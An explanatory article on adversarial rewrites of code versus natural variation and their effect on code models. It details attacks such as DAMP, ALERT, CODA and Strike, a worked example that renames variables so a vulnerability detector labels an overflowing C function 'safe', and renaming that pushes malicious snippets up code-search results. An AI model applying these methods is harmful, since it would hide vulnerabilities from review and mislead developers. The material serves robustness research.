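# Adversarial Rewrites of Code and Natural Variation: How They Differ and How Much Each Matters for AI Developer Tools

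## Same program, different text: adversarial rewrites and natural variation defined

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes source code as input or produces it. Autocompletion, bug finders and coding agents all use code models. A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository over many steps, reading files, running tools and editing. Programmers can write the same program in many ways that behave identically when run, and a code model that gives a correct answer for one version sometimes gives a wrong answer for another. Robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct across these versions.

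Natural variation is the differences in code that arise when people write and maintain software without trying to fool a model. A random rewrite is a behaviour-preserving change chosen at random, without feedback from the model. An adversarial rewrite is a behaviour-preserving change that a person or search program picks because it makes a particular model fail. Researchers disagree about which of these deserves attention first, partly because they measure different things and call them all "robustness".

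### The tasks

In the older tests, the model reads a short piece of code and gives a single answer. In function naming, it predicts a function's name from its body. In summarisation, it writes a sentence describing what the code does. In clone detection, it decides whether two fragments do the same job, which helps maintainers find duplicated code and apply a bug fix everywhere it is needed. In vulnerability detection, it labels a function as vulnerable or safe. Devign, a common dataset for this task, holds 27,318 C and C++ functions from open-source projects.

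Other tasks require the model to produce working code. In program repair, it receives a buggy program and writes a fix, often for one of the 835 bugs in the Defects4J benchmark. Issue resolution is similar, but a coding agent receives a whole repository and a description of the problem. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The usual benchmark for this is SWE-bench. In CyberGym, a newer benchmark, an agent receives a codebase with a known security hole and has to construct an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one.

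### What counts as the same program

A semantics-preserving transformation changes a program's text but not its observable behaviour. Under the definition in *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the two versions must return the same value or raise the same exception on every possible input, and must have the same effects on the outside world. If one halts, so must the other. A slower version still counts as equivalent, because the definition doesn't cover running time.

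Here is a small Python function in four versions:

```python
# 1. Original
def count_over(values, limit):
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > limit:
            count += 1
    return count

# 2. Sensibly renamed
def count_over(values, limit):
    num_above = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > limit:
            num_above += 1
    return num_above

# 3. Renamed to nonsense
def count_over(values, limit):
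    qz7_wub = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > limit:
            qz7_wub += 1
    return qz7_wub

# 4. Dead code added
def count_over(values, limit):
    count = 0
    if False:
        count = 99
    for v in values:
        if v > limit:
            count += 1
    return count
```

All four versions behave the same when run. A developer might well have written the second, would be unlikely to write the third, and might leave something like the fourth behind after debugging. Versions 2 and 3 rename only the local variable, because renaming the parameter `limit` would crash any call in another file that passes it by name, such as `count_over(data, limit=5)`.

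Changes this small can change a model's prediction. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) took a Java function that sorts an array, which the naming model code2vec correctly labelled "sort" with 98.54% confidence. When they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted "contains" with 99.97% confidence. When they kept the original name and declared an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, it predicted "escape" with 100% confidence. They had chosen both wrong labels in advance and computed which variable names would produce them.

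In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) assembled 51 possible transformations, such as turning `a<b` into `b>a`, writing `5` as `(2+3)`, and converting an `if` into a `switch`. They also describe the standard scale for how much two matching code fragments can differ. Type-1 clones differ only in comments and layout. Type-2 clones can also differ in names, types or literal values. Type-3 clones have added, removed or modified statements. Type-4 clones do the same job with dissimilar syntax, as when two people solve the same problem independently.

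### Why tests stand in for proof

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. This follows from Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial question about what programs do. If such an algorithm existed, it could tell whether a program that prints nothing ever stops by comparing it with an endless loop, but no algorithm can tell in general whether a program stops. Researchers can still prove that particular programs are equivalent or that particular rewriting rules preserve behavior, but for large repositories in everyday languages they mostly run the tests.

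Mahmud and colleagues checked their 14 transformations this way on three Python projects with between 10,060 and 19,917 tests each. They applied one transformation at a time, wherever it fitted, and no test's outcome changed. They did not re-run the tests on each combined rewrite, reasoning that a chain of harmless steps is itself harmless. This holds if each step really is harmless, but a test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought to include, and they acknowledge that their result doesn't prove equivalence. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) did test each rewritten codebase, and also replayed the known crashing input to confirm that the security hole had survived. They describe the result as equivalence "modulo the given tests".

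Code transformations that are meant to preserve a program's behaviour sometimes change it. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) took 39 published transformations from the shared code of four earlier papers, ran them on Devign functions and read up to 20 results for each. For 23 of the 39, they found at least one function whose behaviour had changed. One such case was enough for them to reject a transformation, so the result doesn't show that the 23 usually break programs, and the other 16 may contain errors that a longer check would find. Some reported failures of robustness may therefore not be failures. For example, if a rewrite accidentally removes a vulnerability, a model is right to change its verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe".

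### Two measures of robustness

Researchers first drew the contrast between adversarial examples and natural variation for images. An adversarial image contains faint noise, nearly invisible to people, that is computed to change a particular classifier's answer. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) contrasted such noise with common changes in photographs, such as snow, fog, blur and altered brightness. They defined robustness to these common changes as an average and adversarial robustness as a minimum. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) illustrated adversarial change with a panda image whose altered copy looks identical to the original, and natural variation with a traffic sign photographed in sun and in a snowstorm.

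The formulas carry over to code with small changes. Let $f$ be the model and $p$ a program. Let $c(f,v)$ equal 1 if the model's output is correct when it receives version $v$ of the program, and 0 if it is wrong. Average robustness is an expectation over a distribution $D$ of versions of $p$:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f,p) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim D}\,[\,c(f,v)\,]$$

Worst-case robustness is a minimum over an allowed set $S$ of versions of $p$:

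$$R_{\text{worst}}(f,p) = \min_{v \in S}\; c(f,v)$$

Averaging either quantity over many programs gives a score for the model. A coding agent can succeed on one run and fail on another with identical input, so for agents $c(f,v)$ becomes the probability of success, which researchers estimate from repeated runs. Mahmud and colleagues, for instance, ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten ones, then compared the two success rates.

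Natural variation and random rewrites both fit the first formula and differ only in $D$. For natural variation, $D$ is how often developers produce each version, while for random rewrites the generator's designer chooses it. That choice is never neutral. For example, the generator in *A Jagged Frontier* always includes the files that the agent must edit to fix the issue, because a change to irrelevant code would test very little.

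The second formula applies to adversarial rewrites. An attack searches for the minimum, but it usually covers only a small part of the set of equivalent programs, because the set is too large to check in full. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a successful attack proves that its worst-case robustness is zero for that program. A failed attack proves very little, because the search may have missed a rewrite that would have succeeded.

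### A function with 100 versions

Suppose a function has 100 equivalent versions and a model fails on 3 of them. The model succeeds 97% of the time on a version drawn uniformly at random, but its worst-case robustness on this function is zero. It would also be zero if the model failed on 1 version or on 90.

Even an attacker who just draws 50 versions at random and checks the model's answer to each has about a 78% chance ($1 - 0.97^{50}$) of finding a failure. This assumes the same version can be drawn twice; without repeats, the chance rises to about 88%. Each draw is a random rewrite, but the one the attacker keeps is an adversarial rewrite because the attacker chose it based on the model's answer.

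Now suppose developers almost never write the 3 failing versions, which together make up 1 in 10,000 of this function's occurrences in real code. Average robustness under natural variation is then 99.99%. The uniform figure is still 97%, and worst-case robustness is still zero. The attacker's chance is also still 78%, because the attacker draws from all 100 versions regardless of how often developers write them. A developer who came across 50 naturally occurring copies of the function would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure.

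If the 3 failing versions instead follow a popular style and account for 40% of real code, the natural figure drops to 60%, far below the 97% from uniform draws. A random test can therefore overstate or understate how well a model handles real code, depending on how often people write the versions that fail. Nobody has a full table of those frequencies for real software, so researchers estimate them from commit histories or by asking developers which rewrites look natural.

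In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose a middle position between the two measures. They count a model as robust on an input if it fails on no more than a share $\rho$ of the allowed changes. Under uniform draws, the model in the example passes with $\rho$ at 5% and fails with $\rho$ at 1%. They argue that a few rare cases account for most of the accuracy lost in worst-case training, so ignoring those cases recovers accuracy on ordinary inputs. They tested this on images. The measure provides little assurance where somebody is actively looking for the rare cases.

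### Same set or different set

The minimum over a set of program versions cannot exceed the average over the same set. Mahmud and colleagues rely on this when they call the damage from their random rewrites a lower bound and write that a "feedback-guided adversary can only do more damage". They are right about an ideal adversary who can use every rewrite the random rewrite generator can produce. But a particular attack may still do less harm than a natural change, because the two may draw on different sets of versions.

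Of the 28 publications Hort and colleagues collected that use semantics-preserving transformations, 25 rename variables, 12 add dead code, and only three create new functions. *Auto-SPT* (2025) describes a search for the most damaging combination of transformations that an equivalence checker will accept. It also tabulates eleven earlier works, ten of which rename variables. The 51 transformations of Xu and colleagues leave out changes to function interfaces, restructuring across several functions, substituted library calls and alternative algorithms. Developers make these kinds of changes when they tidy up a project.

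Zhu and colleagues give an example from Mongoose, a networking library. Two consecutive commits (saved states of the project) behave identically and contain the same security hole. In the second, a developer had moved a step that copies and transmits data into a helper function, which put two related calls in separate files. An agent found the hole in the first commit, but in the second it followed false leads until its budget ran out. Agents vary so much between runs that this one case could be chance, but the averages are stronger evidence. With rewrites modelled on recurring patterns in real commits, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the company's Codex agent, fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. With the usual synthetic rewrites, it was 49.7%. This shows that an attack limited to renaming and dead code would miss changes on which the model often fails. It doesn't show that natural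 changes do more harm than an attack, because nobody had searched for the synthetic rewrites that would hurt this model most.

Natural variation also includes programs that are not strictly equivalent. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *GenCode*, define natural robustness as performance under a natural shift in the data, such as code with the same functionality written by different programmers. Two such programs may use different algorithms and produce different outputs on unusual inputs that neither programmer considered. If they do, a search limited to behaviour-preserving rewrites of the first program will never find the second.

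## How attacks search for a rewrite that fools the model

An attack takes programs that the model handles correctly and searches for an adversarial rewrite of each. The attack success rate is the share of these programs for which it finds one. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds less often because it needs a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance.

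Attacks also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attack can use the model's internal numbers in its calculations. A black-box attack can use only the outputs, although for most of the black-box attacks below these include the model's confidence in each possible answer. Classifiers usually report these confidences, but a coding agent that replies with text and edits often doesn't.

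### Why the search is hard

An attacker computes the faint noise that fools an image classifier by using calculus to find which way to nudge each pixel. Code can't be changed in such small steps, because no variable name is one per cent of the way from `count` to `total`.

Every candidate must also remain a working program with the same behaviour. In *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) tested GeneticAttack, a method designed for English sentences, on a model that recognises which programming exercise a C or C++ program solves. It changed the model's answer for 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of its rewrites were valid, so its real success rate was 10.3%. Attacks on code therefore use only a few kinds of change, with strict rules. Renaming a variable, for example, means changing every occurrence to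 a legal name that the program doesn't already use.

Even under these rules, there are far too many candidates to try. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) point out that a function with $n$ parameters has roughly $V^n$ possible renamings, where $V$ is the number of words in the model's vocabulary. With three parameters and 5,000 words, that is 125 billion. They also prove that finding the most damaging sequence of transformations is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The corresponding problem for images is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe NP-complete problems are easier. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose the next candidate.

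### DAMP: following the gradient

The renamed sorting function in the previous section came from DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), a white-box method by Yefet and colleagues. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, a score that is high when the model gives the desired label a low probability. DAMP keeps those numbers fixed and changes the program instead.

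To get around the lack of small steps, DAMP works on the form in which a name enters the model. This is a long list with one position for every name in the vocabulary, holding a 1 for the current name and a 0 for every other. A real program can only produce lists of that kind, but the model's arithmetic works just as well with fractions. DAMP can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the list, which estimates for every name in the vocabulary at once how the loss would change if that name's entry grew. Let $\bar{v}$ be the list for the current name, $c$ the program, $\theta$ the model's internal numbers, $J$ the loss and $\eta$ a step size. For a targeted attack towards the wrong label $y_{\text{bad}}$, the new name is the position with the largest value after one step that reduces the loss for that label:

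$$v' = \arg\max\,\big(\bar{v} - \eta\,\nabla_{\bar{v}}\,J(\theta, c, y_{\text{bad}})\big)$$

For an untargeted attack, DAMP steps the other way, increasing the loss for the correct label $y$:

$$v' = \arg\max\,\big(\bar{v} + \eta\,\nabla_{\bar{v}}\,J(\theta, c, y)\big)$$

The gradient is only a straight-line estimate, so DAMP runs the model on the renamed program to check whether the answer changed. If it didn't, DAMP computes a fresh gradient from the new name and tries again. Against code2vec, the function-naming model, DAMP followed the two most promising names at each of two steps, so it tried at most six names. The search took a few seconds. DAMP can also leave the existing code untouched and instead add an unused variable, then search for a name for it that fools the model.

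On Java functions that code2vec had originally named correctly, untargeted renaming succeeded 94% of the time, and adding an unused variable succeeded about 78% of the time. Yefet and colleagues also gave a random search the same number of tries, and it succeeded 66% of the time by renaming and 45% with an unused variable. A handful of random names was therefore usually enough to fool this model, and using the gradient raised the success rate of renaming by 28 points.

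Yefet and colleagues tested targeted attacks on ten randomly chosen labels, and the highest success rate, 89%, was for the easiest label, `mergeFrom`. For the other nine, targeted renaming succeeded between 17% and 52% of the time. A much cruder method, which counted which variable names had appeared most exclusively under a label in the training data, did slightly better on `mergeFrom`, at 91%. This suggests that some successful attacks exploit ordinary associations between names and labels that the model learned in training.

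Two other models, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, were harder to fool. They represent a program as a graph and perform a different task, filling a gap in a C# program by choosing among at most five variables of the right type. DAMP's untargeted attack succeeded 42% of the time against GGNN and 16% against GNN-FiLM, even with more steps. Random changes to the characters of a name succeeded about 4% of the time against either. In one case, DAMP renamed a variable in a different method to `scsqbhj`, and GGNN then filled the gap with `SourceType` where `DestinationType` belonged. The program would still compile with this bug. Yefet and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including the much smaller number of possible answers, so the comparison doesn't show that graph models are inherently safer.

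### The k-adversary: several transformations in a row

DAMP's gradient works well for choosing names, but it can't guide a choice between, say, a `for` loop and a `while` loop. Ramakrishnan and colleagues try structural changes one after another and use the gradient only to choose the names and strings inside them.

They define a $k$-adversary as an attacker who may apply $k$ transformations in sequence, drawn from a fixed set $\mathcal{T}$. Some transformations need a parameter, such as a new variable name. Let $q$ be one sequence of $k$ transformations together with its parameters, $q(x)$ the program that results from applying it to $x$, and $\mathcal{Q}^k$ the set of all such sequences. With $L$ as the loss, $w$ as the model's internal numbers and $y$ as the correct label, the attacker solves

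$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}^k} L(w, q(x), y)$$

The attack applies each sequence of transformations with the parameters left blank. This produces a program with holes, such as `if (false) { int ___ = 0; }` at the start of a function. A gradient step like DAMP's then fills the holes, and the attack records the loss. After trying every sequence, it returns the version with the highest loss.

An attacker who applies $k$ transformations in a row, each chosen from a set $\mathcal{T}$, has $|\mathcal{T}|^k$ possible sequences. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used eight transformations, including adding dead code, inserting print statements, wrapping the function in a try/catch block and three kinds of renaming. That gives 8 sequences for $k=1$, 64 for $k=2$, 512 for $k=3$ and 32,768 for $k=5$. If every transformation had one hole to fill from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there would be $(8 \times 5{,}000)^k$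 complete rewrites, or 40,000 for $k=1$ and 1.6 billion for $k=2$. The attacker can use the gradient to avoid trying every word but still has to search the sequences, and for $k=5$ Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested only a random sample of them.

Researchers attacked two function-naming models, code2seq and a general sequence-to-sequence network, in Java and Python. They scored each model by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the predicted name that is correct with the share of the true name that the model found. On one Java dataset, the sequence-to-sequence model scored 32.3 on the original functions, 17.2 after the attack's best single transformation and 9.8 after five transformations.

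The experiment also compares random and adversarial choices within the same transformation. Wrapping a function in a try/catch block lowered the sequence-to-sequence model's score by 2.5 points when the name of the caught exception was random, and by 9.4 when it was chosen by gradient. Inserting a print statement lowered code2seq's score by 3.8 points with random text and 10.2 with chosen text. Renaming a local variable lowered it by 0.0 points with a random name and 2.5 with a chosen one. A single transformation with chosen parameters often did more damage than five with random ones. A developer who adds a try/catch block is making something like the random choice, so most of the damage in the gradient figures occurs only when someone with access to the model searches for names or text that will cause it.

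### MHM and ALERT: searching from the outside

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still try a change and watch the confidence. Zhang and colleagues did this with MHM, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, which takes its name from a standard method of random sampling. Each round has three stages. MHM picks one of the program's variables or functions at random, picks a random new name from a large vocabulary, and then decides whether to keep the change. If $C(x)[y]$ is the model's confidence in the correct label for the current program and $C(x')[y]$ its confidence after the change, MHM keeps the change with probability

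$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1 - C(x')[y]}{1 - C(x)[y]}\right)$$

If a renaming lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, the ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so MHM always keeps it. If a renaming raises the confidence from 0.8 to 0.9, the ratio is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so MHM keeps it half the time. Accepting some renamings that raise the confidence lets the search get out of dead ends.

On the task of recognising exercises, MHM fooled an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads the program token by token) on 71.3% of programs and ASTNN, which reads the syntax tree, on 92.1%. ASTNN was easier to fool even though it was more accurate on ordinary programs, at 98.2% against the LSTM's 92.9%.

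MHM's names can look absurd. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) shows a small C function in which MHM renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` to fool a model. The paper's own attack, ALERT, fooled the same model by renaming `buffer` to `queue`. ALERT gets its candidates from a pre-trained model of code, a network that has learned from a large collection of programs to fill in missing words. It hides the variable's name, collects 60 likely replacements for each place where the name occurs, and keeps the 30 closest in meaning to the original, as measured by the similarity of the pre-trained model's internal vectors. Programmers in the paper's user study rated ALERT's names far more natural than MHM's.

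ALERT then ranks the variables by importance. It hides each occurrence of a variable in turn, measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops, and adds up these drops to score the variable. Starting with the highest-scoring variable, it tries every candidate name. If one changes the model's answer, the attack stops. Otherwise, ALERT keeps the name that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next variable. This search is greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never revises earlier choices. If it fails, ALERT runs a slower genetic search.

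### A renaming attack by hand

Here is how ALERT would attack a vulnerability detector on a small C function. The confidence scores are invented, and each variable has three candidate names instead of 30.

```c
void save_name(char *input) {
    char buf[16];
    int len = strlen(input);
    memcpy(buf, input, len);
    log_name(buf, len);
}
```

The function copies its input into a 16-byte buffer without checking the length, so a long name overflows the buffer. The detector correctly labels it "vulnerable" with confidence 0.81. The only other label is "safe", so the attack succeeds if it lowers that confidence below 0.5.

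Each of the three variables occurs three times. ALERT hides the occurrences one by one:

| Variable | Confidence with each occurrence hidden | Falls from 0.81 | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `buf` | 0.72, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.03 | 0.23 |
| `len` | 0.76, 0.73, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.01 | 0.14 |
| `input` | 0.80, 0.80, 0.79 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.04 |

It starts with `buf`. The name `tmp` brings the confidence to 0.74, `block` to 0.69 and `data` to 0.66. None of these is below 0.5, so ALERT keeps `data` and turns to `len`. With `data` in place, `n` gives 0.61, `count` gives 0.55 and `size` gives 0.47. The detector now labels the function "safe", and the attack stops:

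```c
void save_name(char *input) {
    char data[16];
    int size = strlen(input);
    memcpy(data, input, size);
    log_name(data, size);
}
```

The overflow is still there, and a reviewer would see nothing odd about the names. The attack queried the model 16 times: once for the original, nine times to measure importance and six to test names. Checking every combination, including the original names, would have taken $4^3 = 64$ queries. With 30 candidates per variable, it would have taken $31^3$, or 29,791, for this function and about 820 trillion for one with ten variables.

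Now suppose `size` had lowered the confidence only to 0.52 and no new name for `input` had helped. The greedy search would have failed. But the effect of one name depends on the others around it, so `block` and `size` together might have lowered the confidence to 0.44. The search would never have tested that pair because it discarded `block` in the first round.

The genetic search can find a rewrite that fools the model. It starts with one rewrite per variable, which changes only that variable and uses the best replacement the greedy search found for it. Each round produces 64 new rewrites, usually by combining parts of two existing ones and otherwise by swapping in a random candidate name. The search then keeps the rewrites that give the model the lowest confidence. For three variables, it can run for 15 rounds, which takes up to 960 more queries.

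### What ALERT achieved

Yang and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two pre-trained models that were among the strongest available for such tasks at the time. They had trained each further on three tasks: vulnerability detection, clone detection, and authorship attribution, in which the model works out which of 66 programmers wrote a file. They also gave MHM access to ALERT's natural-looking names, so that the comparison tested only the search. The success rates were:

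| Task | MHM on CodeBERT | ALERT on CodeBERT | MHM on GraphCodeBERT | ALERT on GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 35.7% | 53.6% | 55.2% | 77.0% |
| Clone detection | 20.1% | 27.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Authorship attribution | 19.3% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 61.5% |

Most of ALERT's advantage came from the greedy search, which by itself reached a 49.4% success rate on vulnerability detection with CodeBERT. The greedy search needed 83% fewer queries than MHM, and the full attack needed about half as many.

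Attack success rates vary more between tasks than between attacks, likely in part because the models were more accurate on some tasks to begin with. CodeBERT was right about 97% of the time on clone detection but only 64% of the time on vulnerability detection, where guessing yes or no would be right about half the time. A model that weak probably gets many of its correct answers by a narrow margin, so a small change to the code is enough to flip them. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because MHM succeeded 92.1% of the time against ASTNN, which was very accurate.

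### CODA: borrowing from reference code

Most of ALERT's queries to the model test names that don't help fool it. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) narrow the search in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*. Their attack, CODA, makes the program under attack look more like programs to which the model already gives a different answer, without changing what the program does.

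The attack first finds the label that the model considers second most likely, since this should be the easiest wrong answer to reach. It then samples 256 programs with this label from the model's training data, choosing only ones that the model classifies correctly. It hides all their variable names so that it compares only their structure, and keeps the 64 most similar to the program under attack as reference programs.

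CODA then changes the structure. Its 20 rules fall into four groups, which exchange `for` and `while` loops, rearrange `if` branches, rewrite arithmetic such as `i++` as `i = i + 1`, and replace constants with variables that hold the same value. CODA sets the probability of applying each rule by how common each structure is in the reference programs. For example, if they contain three `while` loops for every `for` loop, it converts each `for` loop with 75% probability. It generates 64 versions and keeps the one closest to the references, without querying the model about them.

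CODA renames variables last. It pairs the program's variables with names from the reference programs and applies the pairs one at a time, starting with those closest in meaning. It checks the model's output after each renaming and stops as soon as the output changes.

In one example, CodeBERT recognised a sorting function with 96.52% confidence. CODA rewrote the function to resemble a reference program that tests whether a number is a palindrome, using `while` loops and variables named `t` and `len`. It converted the sorting function's loops to `while` and renamed `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`. CodeBERT then labelled the function "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence. ALERT and CARROT, an earlier attack that combines renaming with dead code, had both failed on this function.

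Tian and colleagues tested CODA on five tasks with three pre-trained models, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. On CodeBERT, CODA's average success rate was 73.0%, compared with 42.9% for CARROT and 38.5% for ALERT. It also queried CodeBERT 79% less often than ALERT did. Testing all 15 combinations of model and task took 197 hours with CODA and 375 with ALERT.

To achieve this saving, CODA needs labelled programs from the model's training data. A developer testing their own model has these, but an outsider attacking somebody else's product usually doesn't and would have to find a substitute. So although CODA doesn't need access to the model's internals, it requires more knowledge than ALERT does.

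### Strike: structure first, then names

CODA can only rearrange code by its 20 rules, whereas more recent attacks use a language model to write the changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) took a step in this direction with GraphCodeAttack. The attack looks for code structures that tend to occur with a particular answer from the target model, has a second model fill in the details to suit the program, and inserts the result as dead code. Against GraphCodeBERT on authorship attribution, it succeeded 84% of the time, versus 62% for ALERT.

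*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) presents Strike, an attack that combines structural changes written by a language model with a search for names. Strike first divides the program into small blocks, such as a single loop or a few assignments. The language model OpenChat-3.5 then writes ten alternatives for each block. Strike discards any that don't parse and keeps the five closest to the original.

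Strike applies three kinds of structural change in a fixed order. It first inserts dead code that looks like leftover debugging, then rewrites loops and branches, and finally reorders statements that don't depend on each other. At each stage it tests up to three candidates at a time, builds on whichever lowers the model's confidence most, and narrows the search after two rounds without progress. It stops as soon as the model's answer changes.

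If the structural changes don't fool the model, Strike renames variables. It collects candidate names from programs that look very different from the one under attack and, for each variable, keeps the 30 most similar to the original name. Unlike ALERT, which fixes the order of the variables in advance, Strike tests every candidate for every remaining variable before each renaming and chooses the best. It also accepts renamings that don't help, which gets it past some of the dead ends that would stop a purely greedy search, but it gives up after two of these in a row.

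Averaged over CodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeGPT (a small model for generating code), Strike succeeded on 35.5% of inputs in clone detection (compared with 24.6% for the best competing attack), 98.5% in vulnerability detection (compared with 93.3%) and 73.5% in summarisation (compared with 48.4%). Names were still the weakest point of these models, as they had been for code2vec. When Duan and colleagues removed the search for names, Strike's average success against CodeBERT across the three tasks fell from 77.0% to 28.9%. When they removed all the structural changes instead, it fell only to 63.0%.

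The three success rates aren't equally good evidence of fragility. The 35.5% is the most solid, because the models were over 96% accurate on clone detection. They were right only 64% to 65% of the time on vulnerability detection, so the 98.5% comes from attacking models that already hardly worked. Duan and colleagues write that the vulnerability detection functions come from Juliet, a suite of artificial test programs, but the sizes of their training and test sets and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76% are identical to the figures Yang and colleagues reported for the Devign dataset. Duan and colleagues don't explain the match.

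In summarisation, an attack counts as successful when the model's summary no longer shares any run of four words with the reference summary. A correct summary in different words would also count. The models' summaries overlapped little with the references even before the attack, scoring about 19 to 20 out of 100 on this kind of measure, so some of the 73.5% may be harmless rewordings.

Strike's rewrites come from a language model, so they could change what the program does. Duan and colleagues ran about 88% of the eligible vulnerability cases before and after the rewrite, and over 98% of those gave the same result both times. The success rate was still between 96% and 98% when they counted only attacks that passed this check. For clones and summaries, they relied on automatic checks of the code's structure and on human ratings, because most of those fragments can't run on their own.

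### What Strike costs to run

Strike needed an average of about 906 queries per input against CodeBERT for clone detection, 1,505 for vulnerability detection and 155 for summarisation. It also made four or five requests to the language model for each input. ALERT needed fewer queries than Strike on vulnerability detection and CODA needed fewer on clone detection, but Strike needed the fewest on summarisation.

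Duan and colleagues report average search times of 0.14 to 0.50 per input for CodeBERT and CodeGPT, but don't give the unit in their text. It can hardly be seconds, since no single graphics card could handle five language-model requests and 900 queries in a third of a second. Whatever the unit, Strike was the fastest attack on summarisation, but slower than CODA on clone detection and than ALERT on vulnerability detection.

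These requirements matter little to a developer testing a model on their own machine. They matter more to an outsider, because a thousand near-identical requests to a commercial service cost money and could attract attention. Strike also needs the correct label or a reference summary to measure its progress. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to test models under controlled conditions, not to show that somebody could attack a live service.

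The main tables for this new attack cover older models. CodeBERT dates from 2020 and has about 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and CodeGPT and CodeT5 date from 2021. In a further test on vulnerability detection, Duan and colleagues attacked StarCoderBase-1B, with 1 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with 1.5 billion. Strike succeeded 99.96% of the time against the Qwen model, but that model was right only 62% of the time before the attack. OpenChat-3.5, which generates the rewrites, is several times larger than any of the models under attack. The results don't show how well the same search would work against current coding models, which are far larger and which developers seldom use as yes-or-no classifiers.

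### From small models to large ones

If a rewrite that fools a small, public model also fools a large, private one, an attacker can do all the searching on the small model. Researchers call this transfer. Yefet and colleagues looked for it and found no significant evidence that their rewrites carried over from one model to another.

*Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) reported strong transfer in a different task, code search, where a developer types a question and the system returns the code that matches it best. Most systems turn the question and every piece of code into vectors and compare them. To make an irrelevant or malicious snippet appear near the top for a chosen question, the attacker renames the snippet's variables and functions to bring its vector closer to the question's.

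The method resembles DAMP. It uses the gradient of a small public model, CodeT5+, to estimate how much each possible word piece would raise the similarity, summed over every place the name occurs. It also favours words close to those in the question and keeps the original naming style, such as underscores between words. In one example, the question was "fastest way to load data" and the snippet was a Python function called `write_fits` that writes a table to a file. The attack renamed the function `load_fast` and gave its variables names such as `data` and `to_data`. The similarity score rose from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger that the search did not use.

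Wang and colleagues found that rewrites computed on small models also worked against Voyage-code-3, a commercial search model, and Gemini-3.1-Pro, Google's large general-purpose language model. On one benchmark, the attack lowered the mean reciprocal rank by up to 77 percentage points. This measure is the average of one divided by the correct result's position, so it is 100% when the correct result always comes first and 50% when it always comes second.

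The task probably explains much of the difference from Yefet and colleagues' result. A name like `ttypes` fools code2vec because of a quirk of that model's training, which another model need not share. But a function called `load_fast` might mislead even a person skimming search results for a way to load data quickly, and any search model that uses names will tend to rank it higher for that query.

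## What the surveys of this literature cover and leave out

Researchers have published dozens of attacks like the ones above, and several teams have surveyed them. The surveys largely agree on how to classify attacks, but they are much less useful for deciding whether attacks matter more than natural variation, partly because of their criteria for including papers.

### How the surveys chose their papers

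*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers 68 papers, 40 of which present adversarial attacks. The researchers searched six databases for work published between 2018 and August 2024. Each of their 407 keyword pairs joined a term for code models or their tasks, such as "code completion", to a term for security, such as "adversarial example". The search returned 12,142 different papers, of which they kept 60, and they found another eight by following citations. A paper qualified only if it presented an approach to the security of code models, such as an attack or a defence. An earlier survey in Chinese by some of the same researchers, *Survey on Security of Deep Code Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covers 32 papers on this subject.

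Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built ALERT, collected 79 papers in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*. Their collection is larger, but their table of adversarial attacks lists only 22 papers because they also cover poisoning and privacy attacks. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with a model's training, often to plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave whenever a particular trigger appears in its input. In a privacy attack, someone tries to extract a model's training data or copy its abilities. Chen and colleagues also cover backdoors, with 16 papers on planting them.

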